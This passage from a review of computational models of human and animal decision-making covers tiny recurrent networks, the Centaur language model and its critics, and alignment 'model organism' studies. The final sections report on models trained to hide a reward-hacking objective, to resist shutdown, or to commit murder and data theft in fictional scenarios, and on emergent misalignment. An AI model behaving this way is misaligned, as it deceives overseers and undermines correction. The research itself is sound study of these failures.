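McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010) replied in *Letting structure emerge* that such structures may exist only in the researcher's description. They argued that trees, rules and grammars are approximate descriptions of what many simple processes produce together. Ants, for example, build elaborate nests without a plan because each ant carries grains of dirt outside when certain gases build up. They preferred networks that develop their structure through training, like the one that Saxe and colleagues later simplified and solved.

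McClelland and colleagues' main example is a mistake babies make when reaching for a hidden toy. An experimenter hides the toy several times in place A, and the baby finds it there. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the baby watches, but babies of 8 to 10 months still reach for A. The traditional explanation is that they have not yet grasped that objects exist independently of their own actions. McClelland and colleagues instead use a model of reaching in which the memory of earlier reaches to A competes with the sight of the toy at B. If the baby has to wait a few seconds, the memory has the stronger effect and the baby reaches for A. Experimenters can produce or remove the error by changing the delay, the number of earlier reaches or how eye-catching the covers are. Babies sometimes reach back to A even when there is no toy, which the traditional explanation does not account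 for.

Griffiths's and McClelland's groups both accepted that probability matters to the mind, but they disagreed about what to hold fixed. Griffiths and colleagues specify the hypotheses and leave the mechanism open, and they stressed that they did not expect the brain to apply Bayes' rule explicitly. McClelland and colleagues specify how connections change and leave the structure open.

Each approach makes some errors hard to detect. McClelland and colleagues complained that researchers can credit an ideal model with every success and blame every failure on the mechanism they have not yet described. This is a version of Roberts and Pashler's objection. It mostly does not apply to the comparison of trees and spaces, because either model could have done worse than the other. Griffiths and colleagues replied that neural networks are opaque, so researchers may not know why one succeeds, and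 that the networks simplify real neurons so much that their mechanism may be wrong too.

Griffiths and colleagues also argued that structured statistical models came closer to human performance in language, vision and reasoning than the other approaches psychologists had considered. That has not held up, since the most capable systems in these fields are now large neural networks. This weakens the argument that these abilities require built-in structure, but it does not show that people learn the way the networks do.

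### Networks of one to four units

Li and colleagues tried to avoid choosing the rule in advance while keeping the model simple enough to interpret. They used small networks with a limited number of state variables and let training find the rule that updates them. The networks are built from gated recurrent units, which can learn how much of their old value to keep at each trial.

They tested the networks on eight sets of data from six tasks. Besides the monkeys' task, rats and mice performed a two-stage task, in which each action usually led to one of two states but sometimes to the other. Each state had its own chance of a reward, and these chances occasionally switched. In a harder version, the usual destinations of the actions switched too. People performed three tasks with more options or more stages. The table leaves out two further sets of data, from ten mice each:

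| Task | Subjects | Trials | Best network size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options that swap | 2 monkeys | 15,500 in total | 2 units |
| Two-stage | 4 rats | 33,957 in total | 2 units, statistically tied with the best |
| Two-stage with changing destinations | 17 mice | 230,237 in total | 4 units |
| Three options that swap | 1,010 people | 160 each | 5–20 units |
| Four options with drifting rewards | 918 people | 150 each | 5–20 units |
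| Original two-stage | 1,961 people | 200 each | 5–20 units |

The fairest comparison is between models with the same number of state variables, because they summarise the past with the same number of values. On the animal data, the networks beat all the classical models of equal size at every size tested. On the human data, networks with only two to four units also beat all the classical models of equal size, though larger networks did better still.

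Li and colleagues used **nested cross-validation** because the networks had many more parameters than the classical models. Choosing settings, such as when to stop training, is a kind of fitting, so the final score must come from trials that were not used to choose them. The researchers held out each tenth of an animal's trials in turn. They trained networks on eight of the other nine parts and used the remaining part to choose the settings, then rotated these roles. They tested only the selected network on the held-out trials. They rejected the BIC for this comparison because the number of parameters is a poor measure of a neural network's flexibility.

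They also ran the kind of check that Wilson and Collins recommend, testing the small networks on choices simulated with known learning rules. The networks predicted these choices about as well as the true rule did, and the best network had the same number of state variables as that rule. This makes it less likely that the networks predicted real data better by fitting noise.

The gains were small in some tasks, and Li and colleagues put more weight on their consistency across species. *How Do We Reach Decisions?*, a UC San Diego press release about the study, is less cautious and says the networks predict choices "much better" than classical models because those models assume optimal behaviour. The ideal Bayesian learners do assume this, but many of the other classical models include forgetting or a habit of repeating choices, and the networks predicted choices better than those too.

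### What the fitted networks revealed

A network with one unit carries a single number from trial to trial, so researchers can draw everything it does on one graph. Li and colleagues used the logarithm of the odds of choosing option 1 over option 2:

$$L = \ln \frac{P(1)}{P(2)}$$

Zero means indifference. For every combination of action and reward, they plotted the change in L against its current value.

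In the Rescorla-Wagner example, L equals β(Q₁ − Q₂), so the first two rewards raise it from 0 to 0.625 and then to 0.9375. Each reward moves L half the remaining distance to 1.25, the value it would approach if option 1 were always rewarded. The graph for a reward is therefore a straight line whose slope depends on the learning rate. A Bayesian learner's graph curves because a surprising reward hardly changes the beliefs of a learner who is almost certain.

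The network fitted to one monkey behaved more like the first kind of learner. An unexpected reward changed its preference a lot, and repeated failures moved it towards indifference, whereas a Bayesian learner would have come to favour the other option. But the lines were curved, so the learning rate depended on how strong the current preference was. The network also tended to repeat actions, but only when its preference was strong, and it had a bias towards one option that depended on reward. None of the classical models in the comparison had these features.

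The two-unit network led to a new rule. After a failure, the value of the chosen option moved towards the value of the other option. The classical models had moved it towards zero. Li and colleagues used a program that searches for short equations to write this down:

$$Q_{\text{chosen}} \leftarrow Q_{\text{chosen}} + \alpha_0\,(Q_{\text{other}} - Q_{\text{chosen}})$$

In the example above, the failure on the third trial cut the value of option 1 from 0.875 to 0.4375 and its chance of being chosen to 0.46. With the new rule and α₀ = 0.5, the value falls only to 0.6875 and the chance to 0.62. Further failures alone can never push the value below that of the other option. A classical model with this rule predicted the monkey's choices better than models with ordinary forgetting and almost as well as the two-unit network.

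This result partly answers Roberts and Pashler's objection. The flexible network could have fitted many kinds of behaviour, so its good score was weak evidence for any particular rule. The new equation is much less flexible, but it nearly matched the network's score. It still might not describe what happens in the monkey's brain, but other researchers can now test it on new animals.

Another unexpected pattern appeared when an action led to its less usual state and the animal found a reward there. The networks fitted to the rats then moved towards indifference between the two actions. A learner that tracks only its actions would repeat the same action, while a learner that knows which action usually leads to each state would switch to the other one to get back to the rewarded state. The effect was weaker among the mice in the harder task. Animals with a stronger effect tended to do better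 at the task, with a correlation of 0.62. This makes the effect less likely to be just a flaw in the fitting, but it does not show that the indifference caused the better performance.

Networks with more than two units are harder to draw, so Li and colleagues approximated each change in preference in these networks with a linear equation and read off its coefficients. The results for people are therefore less complete than those for the monkeys. They suggest, for example, that a reward can lower the value people place on the options they did not choose.

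The same graphs can help correct explanations of how artificial networks make choices. Li and colleagues trained a 48-unit network to earn as many rewards as possible in the two-stage task. Its graphs looked much more like those of a Bayesian learner that tracks which state currently gives more reward than those of a learner that plans with a model of which action leads where. They deviated slightly from the Bayesian learner's graphs, depending on the exact order of earlier events. Earlier researchers had concluded from summary statistics that such networks plan with a model.

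### The cost in data

With few trials, training cannot accurately estimate the 40 or more parameters of a small network, and a slightly wrong rule with only three parameters predicts better. The networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to predict better than the classical models. Animal experiments often provide that many, but people in the three human tasks completed at most 200.

The researchers solved this with **knowledge distillation**. They first trained a larger "teacher" network on all the subjects together, with a label to identify each one. They then trained a tiny "student" network to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for one subject. These probabilities give the student more information about each trial than the recorded choice, which shows only which option the animal took. For example, the teacher might assign a probability of 0.72 to one option and 0.28 to the other.

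For one mouse performing the harder two-stage task, the student network needed about 350 trials to outperform the best classical model of the same size. A network trained on that mouse alone needed 3,000. However, the teacher had also learned from the other mice, and the 17 mice averaged more than 13,000 trials each. Distillation reduces the data needed from one individual by using data from the others, so some patterns in a student network may be more typical of the group than of the individual it models.

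Limited data can also lead a study to find too few state variables, because a network trained on a short record may miss something that influences an animal only over very long periods. A study can also find too many, because a network may need extra units to imitate a complicated rule that has few variables.

### Other ways to constrain a flexible model

Limiting the number of units is a blunt constraint, because even two units can influence each other in complicated ways. A **disentangled recurrent network** limits the flow of information instead. It updates each state variable separately and adds random noise to every channel through which information can reach that update. Training can reduce the noise in a channel, but each reduction adds to the loss:

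$$\text{loss} = \text{negative log-likelihood} + \lambda \sum_j I_j$$

Here Iⱼ is the amount of information that passes through channel j, and λ is a penalty that the researcher sets. A channel stays open only if its information improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Suppose a researcher fits such a network to choices from a Rescorla-Wagner learner. The update for option 1 needs only its old value, whether the learner chose it and whether a reward followed, so the channel carrying the value of option 2 should fill with noise. For an animal that follows the rule found in the monkey, that channel should stay open. Networks of this design, fitted to choices simulated from known models, recovered the form of those models. If the researcher set λ too high, the penalty would erase real but weak influences.

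Another approach restricts models to short computer programs. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025) uses a large language model to generate programs that model how people or animals learn and decide. The search is automatic, but a researcher can read the resulting program as a hypothesis.

### Toy models for toy tasks

If one to four units can predict an animal's choices, much larger models may add only difficulty. *Not playing around*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, argues that toy tasks may need only toy models. Experimenters often reduce an animal's surroundings to a light or a sound and its actions to a choice between two levers. The essay questions the value of studying such tasks with a model like Centaur, a language model adapted to predict human choices, which has more than 70 billion parameters. It compares such a model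 to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story, which is useless because it is as large as the kingdom it shows.

The essay also recommends toy models for testing research methods, because a researcher can check the answer. In one case, researchers needed only a network with a single hidden neuron to show that silencing one neuron or connection at a time gives a misleading account of how the network works. They developed a method that silences combinations, and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters.

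The argument about size depends heavily on the tasks. Li and colleagues expected so few state variables in the animal experiments, because the animals had only two actions and always chose from the same starting point. Their result shows that two state variables are enough to predict a monkey's choices in this experiment as well as current methods can, but not that its decisions are this simple in other tasks. The best networks for people, who had more complicated tasks, were several times larger.

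The essay concedes that some phenomena appear only in larger models. In deep networks trained to recognise images, for instance, successive layers seem to respond to edges, then shapes, then whole objects, and the smallest toy models could not show this. Toy models would also do poorly on the more natural tasks that neuroscientists increasingly use. The essay still recommends using the simplest model that works for those tasks, though nobody can say in advance how small that is.

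## Using a large language model as a model of human behaviour

Li and colleagues trained their small networks separately for each task. With a large language model, researchers can instead use one very flexible model for almost any experiment that can be described in words. The best-known attempt is Centaur, from *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Binz, Akata and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on more than 10 million human choices.

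### Turning experiments into text

The choices come from Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments with 60,092 people. Binz and colleagues rewrote each person's session as a text containing the instructions, what the person saw on each trial, which key they pressed and what happened next. In one experiment, the text describes two slot machines, B and C, and reports that the person pressed C and lost 8 points, pressed B and got nothing, and so on. Other experiments involve gambles, memory tests, or predicting the weather from tarot cards.

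The researchers left Llama's own parameters unchanged. Beside each large table of weights W, they added two narrow tables, L₁ and L₂, and trained only those. If X is the list of numbers that enters a layer, the output becomes

$$Y = XW + \alpha\, X L_1 L_2$$

where α sets how much the addition counts. L₁ has only eight columns and L₂ only eight rows. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, the new tables contain 128,000 numbers, compared with 64 million in W. In total the additions came to 0.15% of Llama's parameters, or about 100 million. The loss counted only the tokens that record a person's choice, so Centaur learned to predict what people did and not how experimenters word their instructions.

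### New people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the people in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They compared it with Llama before fine-tuning and with 14 published specialised models, both cognitive and statistical, including the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Centaur predicted the held-out people's choices better than the specialised model in all but one experiment. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the choice a person made. The specialised models scored 0.56, or 57%.

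They also tried three experiments that were not in the training data:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-stage task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Some of these tests are closer to the training data than others. Psych-101 contains the spaceship version of the two-stage task, and experiments with two slot machines or with more than three. It contains no logical reasoning tasks, so the last row is the best evidence in the table for transfer to a new kind of task. The cognitive model's score of 0.98 is close to the 1.10 expected from guessing among three options, but this is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because it had to use parameters fitted to a task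 with two machines. A psychologist would normally refit them.

The cognitive models were at a similar disadvantage in the first row, because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everybody. Suppose half the participants always take a small payment now and the other half always wait for a larger one. A model with the same parameters for everyone gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and scores 0.69 throughout. Centaur's input includes each person's earlier answers, so after a few trials it can predict which option that person will choose. Some of its lead may therefore come from adapting to individuals, which psychologists usually do by fitting their models to each person separately.

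*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) offers a wider test with Psych-201, a new dataset of almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better than Llama by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. The fine-tuning that developers usually use to turn models into assistants had the opposite effect. It made predictions slightly worse, by 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. Telling a model a participant's age, gender, nationality and similar details barely changed its predictions for that person. Most studies that use language models in place of human participants use assistants, so they start from the less suitable version.

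Centaur's size matters mainly for new tasks. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. With larger added tables, a model of 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.513 on new people in familiar experiments, slightly better than their reproduction of Centaur, which scored 0.524 (lower is better). This supports the suspicion in The Transmitter's essay that 70 billion parameters are far more than such tasks need. On 18 new experiments, however, the eight most directly comparable models scored between 0.788 and 1.033, and the largest in each family did best. Only three of the fourteen beat the best model that had not been fine-tuned on human choices.

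### Predicting one choice and generating a whole run

All these scores measure how well a model predicts a person's next choice, given that person's real choices so far. The repeating model from Palminteri and colleagues' example did well on such a test, although it could not respond to rewards when run on its own. A model's performance can differ greatly between these two conditions.

Consider a person who chooses between two slot machines 100 times. Machine 1 pays out more often at first, machine 2 is better from the middle onwards, and the person switches once, soon after the change. The record contains 99 transitions from one choice to the next: 98 repetitions and one switch. A model that repeats the last choice with probability 0.95, whatever the rewards, has an average negative log-likelihood of

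$$\frac{98 \times (-\ln 0.95) + 1 \times (-\ln 0.05)}{99} \approx 0.08$$

Guessing gives a loss of 0.69. A model that follows the rewards and gives each of the person's choices a probability of 0.85 has a loss of 0.16, twice that of the repeating model.

The ranking reverses when the models have to make all the choices themselves. The reward-following model would move to machine 2 when the payouts change. The repeating model would switch about five times in 100 trials, at moments unrelated to the payouts, and would choose the worse machine about half the time. Fitting it better, with a repetition probability of 98/99, improves its score to 0.056, but it still switches at a random moment, once on average. It predicted well only because it used the person's earlier choices, which already reflected the rewards.

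Binz and colleagues knew of this problem and ran Centaur on its own choices in three tasks. In the two-stage task, for example, some people plan ahead and others repeat what was rewarded, and Centaur's simulated runs showed a similar mixture. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) then compared prediction and generation in three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion.

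One task was like the example above, with payout rates of 80% and 20% that swapped after trial 50. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated Rescorla-Wagner learner better than the assistant version of Llama did, but it adapted less to the swap when it made its own choices. In some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama's own choices followed the change more closely. Because the choices to be predicted came from a simulation rather than from people, this test measures how the models respond to rewards and only indirectly how much they resemble humans.

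Both teams simulated the horizon task, which did use human data, but they drew different conclusions. A participant makes four instructed choices between two slot machines, then either one or six free choices. People with six choices left are more willing to try the machine that looks worse, because they can still use what they learn. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points and people earned 52.78, and that both explored the less familiar machine to a similar degree. They treated averages within 3 points as equivalent, a generous margin given that the standard deviation of the human scores was 2.90. Namazova and colleagues measured how often choices were optimal as the free choices ran out. Centaur showed neither the effect of having more choices left nor the improvement that people show over the six choices. The task was designed to measure these patterns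 over time, and different patterns can produce similar averages, so the two findings are compatible.

The last task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is not in Psych-101. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number without being told which, and the rule changes from time to time. A four-parameter cognitive model predicted the choices of held-out students better than Centaur did, and generated more human-like behaviour. Centaur too often kept a rule after feedback that it was wrong, and too often abandoned one that was right.

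### What the predictions depend on

If Centaur relies heavily on a person's earlier choices, that would explain why it predicts choices better than it generates them. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) argue that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices. They found that in some tasks it could beat the cognitive models even without a description of the task, and that in others it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were missing.

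Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text in the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with a false instruction always to answer "J", or deleted everything except the choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models in all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and in two when only the choices were left, but it always did significantly worse than with the original text. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

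The false instruction is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Centaur's task is to predict a person's next choice, and the person in the record was not following the instruction, so Centaur was right to ignore it. Removing the instructions also leaves many clues about the task. In a task about planting trees, for instance, the remaining text reports each tree's leafiness, whether the person planted it and how many points planting it would have earned. The condition with only the choices is stronger evidence, because nothing in it reveals what the task was.

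In their paper, Binz and colleagues also estimated the **noise ceiling**, the best score any model could reach given the randomness in people's answers, for two experiments, one on gambles and one on payments now or later. Centaur exceeded the estimated ceiling because the estimate ignored patterns across a person's answers. When the researchers made Centaur predict each answer without seeing the earlier ones, it only matched the specialised models and reached about half the estimated ceiling. Its lead in these experiments therefore came from the earlier answers. Those answers reveal how patient or cautious someone is, as well as any habit of pressing the same key, so using them is not merely a shortcut.

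Oh and Gobet ran the broadest test of what such models use, on 27 experiments and eight of their own smaller models. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained after each change to the text:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{changed}}}{\ln k - \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

Here k is the number of options and NLL is the negative log-likelihood. With two options, a model that goes from 0.50 to 0.53 keeps 84% of its advantage, because guessing scores 0.69. The averages were as follows:

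| Text the model received | R |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Stimuli and outcomes replaced by vague words, such as "some points" | −0.12 |
| Only the earlier choices and a minimal instruction | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions reduced the models' accuracy only slightly, which agrees with Liu and Ding. But accuracy fell sharply when the input left out what people saw and what happened to them, so earlier choices alone cannot explain the models' accuracy in most of these experiments.

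A model that only lacked information could still get an R of zero by guessing, so the negative values mean that the altered text misled the models, perhaps because nothing like it appeared in their training data. Part of the loss may therefore come from the strange wording and not from the missing content. A model trained only on earlier choices would give a fairer estimate of how well those choices predict later ones.

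Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials in two experiments. In one, people pick the odd one out of three unrelated objects, so the order of trials carries no information, and shuffling hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In the other, each offer of money depends on the previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. A model that had learned only to continue sequences should have been sensitive to order in both experiments.

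### A model without a theory

Even if Centaur did use all the right information and generate realistic choices, psychologists would still not know how it produced them. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes this objection. It also argues that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely, meaning on effects that are informative about psychological theory, and that the model lacks basic human limits.

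Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, gave examples of the missing limits in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a news report from *Science*. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven, and it could be made to respond in a reaction-time test within 1 millisecond. Centaur was trained on records of people attempting a similar memory task, because Psych-101 includes a digit-span test. But experimenters are unlikely to give anyone 256 digits, and nothing in the design of a language model would make its memory fail where a person's does. A constrained model with a built-in memory limit would predict that recall fails at some point, even if it got the size of the limit wrong.

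Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which show the same time by different mechanisms. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) support this argument with an experiment. They gave other language models information about the two-stage task without fine-tuning them on it. Some predicted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur, and their internal values also matched brain activity closely. Binz and colleagues had reported that fine-tuning brought Centaur's internal values closer to human brain activity. If models without that training can match brain activity about as well, the match is little evidence that Centaur has acquired the mechanisms of human thought.

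Centaur's developers concede part of the objection. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025), they write that highly predictive models "offer limited insight into the underlying cognitive mechanisms", and the original Centaur paper describes turning the model into a unified theory as the next step. Centaur therefore predicts behaviour but does not yet provide even a how-possibly explanation, because nobody has identified the mechanism inside it.

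Binz told *Science* that researchers could use Centaur to try out experiments before recruiting people, or to develop new theories. Trying out an experiment requires Centaur to generate choices, because there are no human choices yet to feed into it, and Namazova and colleagues found it unreliable at generating them. Researchers who want to improve a theory, however, already have people's choices and need only predictions from Centaur.

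### Repairing a simple model with a flexible one

The method for improving theories in this way predates Centaur. When a simple model mispredicts a choice, the cause may be a flaw in the model or just randomness in the person. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths proposed in 2020 to separate the two by comparing the simple model with a more flexible one, choice by choice:

$$\text{regret} = \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{simple}} - \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{flexible}}$$

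Suppose the simple model gave a person's choice a probability of 0.3. If the flexible model gave it 0.9, the regret is 1.10, so the choice was predictable and the simple model missed something. If the flexible model gave it only 0.35, the regret is 0.15, and the choice may have been mostly chance. The researcher looks for what the high-regret choices have in common, adds it to the simple model and repeats the comparison. This method is called **scientific regret minimisation**.

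Large data sets made such comparisons possible. In 2021 Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network on about 13,000 problems in which people chose between gambles. According to Oh and Gobet, the network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. It also rediscovered that each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, which is a central idea of prospect theory, a well-known theory of risky choice. Finally, it showed that the value people give an option depends on its context, which the theories had not formalised.

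Few experiments are large enough to train a network of their own. Binz and colleagues used Centaur instead, on an experiment with fewer than 100 participants. People chose the better of two products after seeing which of four experts approved of each. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time when their ratings of the two products differed. The original study had considered three rules, each of which adds up the approvals with different weights. The table applies them to a case where experts 1 and 4 approve of product A and experts 2, 3 and 4 approve of product B:

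| Rule | Weights of the experts | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by accuracy | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Count approvals equally | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Follow the best expert who distinguishes the products | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.875 |

Binz and colleagues first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, to explain the participants' choices. One of its answers combined two of the rules: choose the product with more approvals, and follow the best expert only if there is a tie. The researchers turned this into a formal model and scored it with the Akaike information criterion:

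$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\,LL$$

The symbols mean the same as in the BIC, and lower is again better, but the penalty is 2 points per parameter regardless of the number of trials. The new rule scored 181.7, better than the three original rules but much worse than Centaur's 72.5.

They then inspected the ten choices with the highest regret. In all of them, the person had chosen the product with fewer approvals but the backing of a better expert, like product A in the table. The rule from DeepSeek-R1 could never favour A there, because B has more approvals. The researchers replaced its either-or structure with a weighted average:

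$$w = \sigma\, w_{\text{best expert}} + (1-\sigma)\, w_{\text{equal}}$$

The parameter σ lies between 0 and 1, and A wins if σ is above 0.8. When σ is 0.9, the four weights are 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125, so the best expert outweighs any two of the others but not all three. This model scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, and anyone can read what it does.

The result also illustrates why the doubts about Centaur matter less in this role. The choices with high regret led the researchers to the experts' ratings. If Centaur had relied on people's habits of pressing one key, those choices would have shown a pattern in the key presses instead. The repaired rule also predicts people well without Centaur. But the researchers devised it after looking at choices by the same people they scored it on, so it still needs a test on new participants.

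Inspecting the high-regret choices by hand is slow, and Binz, Rmus and colleagues have automated it. They gave these choices and the simple model's code to another language model, Qwen3-32B, which rewrote the code. After five rounds on the same experiment, the rewritten models had an average AIC of 80.72, and the best reached 71.73. Several gave extra weight to the best expert, much like the rule the researchers had found by hand.

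The method can find only what the flexible model already predicts. If Centaur misses a regularity in people's choices, the regret for those choices is low and they look like noise. This is most likely in experiments unlike those in Psych-101. Theories of behaviour in such experiments may also need the most improvement, and Oh and Gobet consider models like Centaur untested there as a guide to how much behaviour is predictable.

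## Training a language model to show one chosen behaviour

Centaur's developers fine-tuned a language model to imitate people across as many experiments as possible. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as intended, often fine-tune a language model to show just one behaviour that they can easily measure. The model is still too large and complex for anyone to analyse fully, but the researchers know what they trained into it, so they can check whether a method detects, explains or removes the behaviour.

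A **model organism** is a language model that researchers deliberately train to show an unwanted behaviour so that they can study it. Evan Hubinger and three colleagues argued for this approach in 2023. Nobody had clear examples of the failures that worried them most, such as a model deceiving its developers, so they proposed creating controlled ones. They took the name from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for other animals.

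Researchers can use a model organism to test investigators as well as theories. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model's developers had trained it to exploit flaws in the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it did so. Because the developers knew the objective, they could tell which teams had found it and with which techniques.

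### Putting answers in a box

The trained behaviour can also be harmless. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to put its final answers in a box. They fine-tuned it on worked solutions to mathematics questions but wanted it to box its answers to all other questions too, as a stand-in for properties that developers want in every conversation. The examples fit "box every answer" and "box answers to mathematics questions" equally well. When asked for gift advice, facts or technical instructions, the model boxed only 10.3% of its answers.

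They then added one sentence to each training response, in which the model says it always boxes its final answer. This raised the rate on other questions to 94.5%. The idea came from *Teaching Claude Why*, a 2026 Anthropic study in which training on the reasons for a behaviour made the behaviour generalise better.

The simple explanation is that the model learned the general rule because the training data stated it. A plausible mechanism is that the model writes the sentence and then acts consistently with it. In support of this, the model boxed more answers when the researchers put the sentence at the start of its response. In another version, they left the boxed answer out of the loss, so training never directly rewarded the box, but the model still boxed 97.4% of its answers.

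But the researchers also tried sentences that had nothing to do with boxes. The most effective was "This is one question from a larger set of problems."

| Sentence added to the training responses | Other answers boxed |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| Least effective neutral sentence | 21.5% |
| Most effective neutral sentence | 62.5% |
| Stated reason | 94.5% |

The reason produces an increase of 84 percentage points, which is 32 points more than the most effective neutral sentence produces and 73 more than the least effective one. Its content therefore accounts for between 38% and 87% of the increase, depending on which neutral sentence is the right comparison. Without the neutral sentences, a researcher would attribute the whole increase to the content of the reason.

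De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for the effect of the neutral sentence. It doesn't mention boxes, so the model can't be acting consistently with a statement about them. A familiar opening might trigger the habit of boxing by making a new answer resemble the training examples, but that wouldn't explain why one neutral sentence works about three times as well as another.

### From toy behaviours to alignment training

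The researchers also trained a similar model to show two richer behaviours, concern for animals and resistance to being shut down. Another model, GPT-4.1, wrote the training responses and then rewrote them to make the reasons more explicit. Both behaviours were stronger after training on the explicit reasons than after training on responses that gave ordinary practical reasons instead. But the practical reasons for avoiding a shutdown still included arguments for keeping the model running, so the experiment compares more and less explicit reasons and does not show what happens without any.

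Two other lessons went in the opposite direction, from model organisms to alignment training. One was that training a model on text from a different model can damage its abilities. De la Fuente and Conmy looked for this damage in a method that Chloe Li and colleagues had developed to improve a model's behaviour. In that method, Qwen3-32B learns to answer in the light of a philosophy of impermanence, from responses that Claude Opus wrote. The philosophy is supposed to make the model less self-interested, so the researchers measured how often it committed murder or smuggled out data in fictional scenarios. They measured its abilities with a set of difficult science questions:

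| Fine-tuning | Science questions answered correctly | Misbehaviour in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's responses | 48% | 2–3% |
| Claude's responses mixed with Qwen's own answers to ordinary questions | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's responses first, Qwen's own answers afterwards | 71% | 41% |

Training on Claude's responses alone improved the behaviour but damaged the model's abilities. Mixing in Qwen's own answers from the start avoided most of the damage, while adding them afterwards restored the abilities but undid the improvement in behaviour. The last row comes from a separate series of runs, so the exact difference is uncertain. The abilities did not recover when Claude Sonnet answered the same ordinary questions, so the questions alone do not explain the recovery.

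The other lesson was to check whether a trained behaviour survives later, harmless training. One of Li's released models lost up to 88% of its improvement this way. A second model, first trained on documents about the philosophy, lost at most 39%. De la Fuente and Conmy ran this comparison only once, and they concede that perhaps none of their transfers was very surprising. The transfers support using cheap experiments to find a good training recipe, but they are weaker evidence about mechanisms, which remain unclear even for the boxes.

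### Emergent misalignment

Some model organisms show many behaviours that were not in their training examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which every answer contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This spread from a narrow bad behaviour to many others is called **emergent misalignment**.

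Betley and colleagues trained two kinds of control model. One learned from secure code, and the other learned from the same insecure code but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that the insecure code caused broad misalignment only when it implied bad intentions.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) later reported, however, that models trained on the teaching version sometimes gave misaligned answers after an instruction that mentioned a class on cybersecurity. Dubiński and colleagues found the same with GPT-4.1, which gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt described materials for a class. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case. The legitimate purpose had therefore confined GPT-4.1's misalignment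 to certain contexts instead of preventing it. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment in smaller models, which are cheaper to train and whose internals anyone can inspect. Edward Turner and colleagues created training sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, one on each set. They then asked each copy 168 questions outside the training topics, eight times each. A separate language model judged 26.8% of the medical model's answers to be both coherent and misaligned, compared with 34.5% of the financial model's and 27.3% of the sports model's. Haseeb and Tahir also found that some of the same attention components contributed to the misalignment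 in all three models.

### What a misalignment rate measures

Such rates depend on the questions, the judge and the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 training sets each and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded questions on the topic of the training data. If a model showed a behaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its score is

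$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

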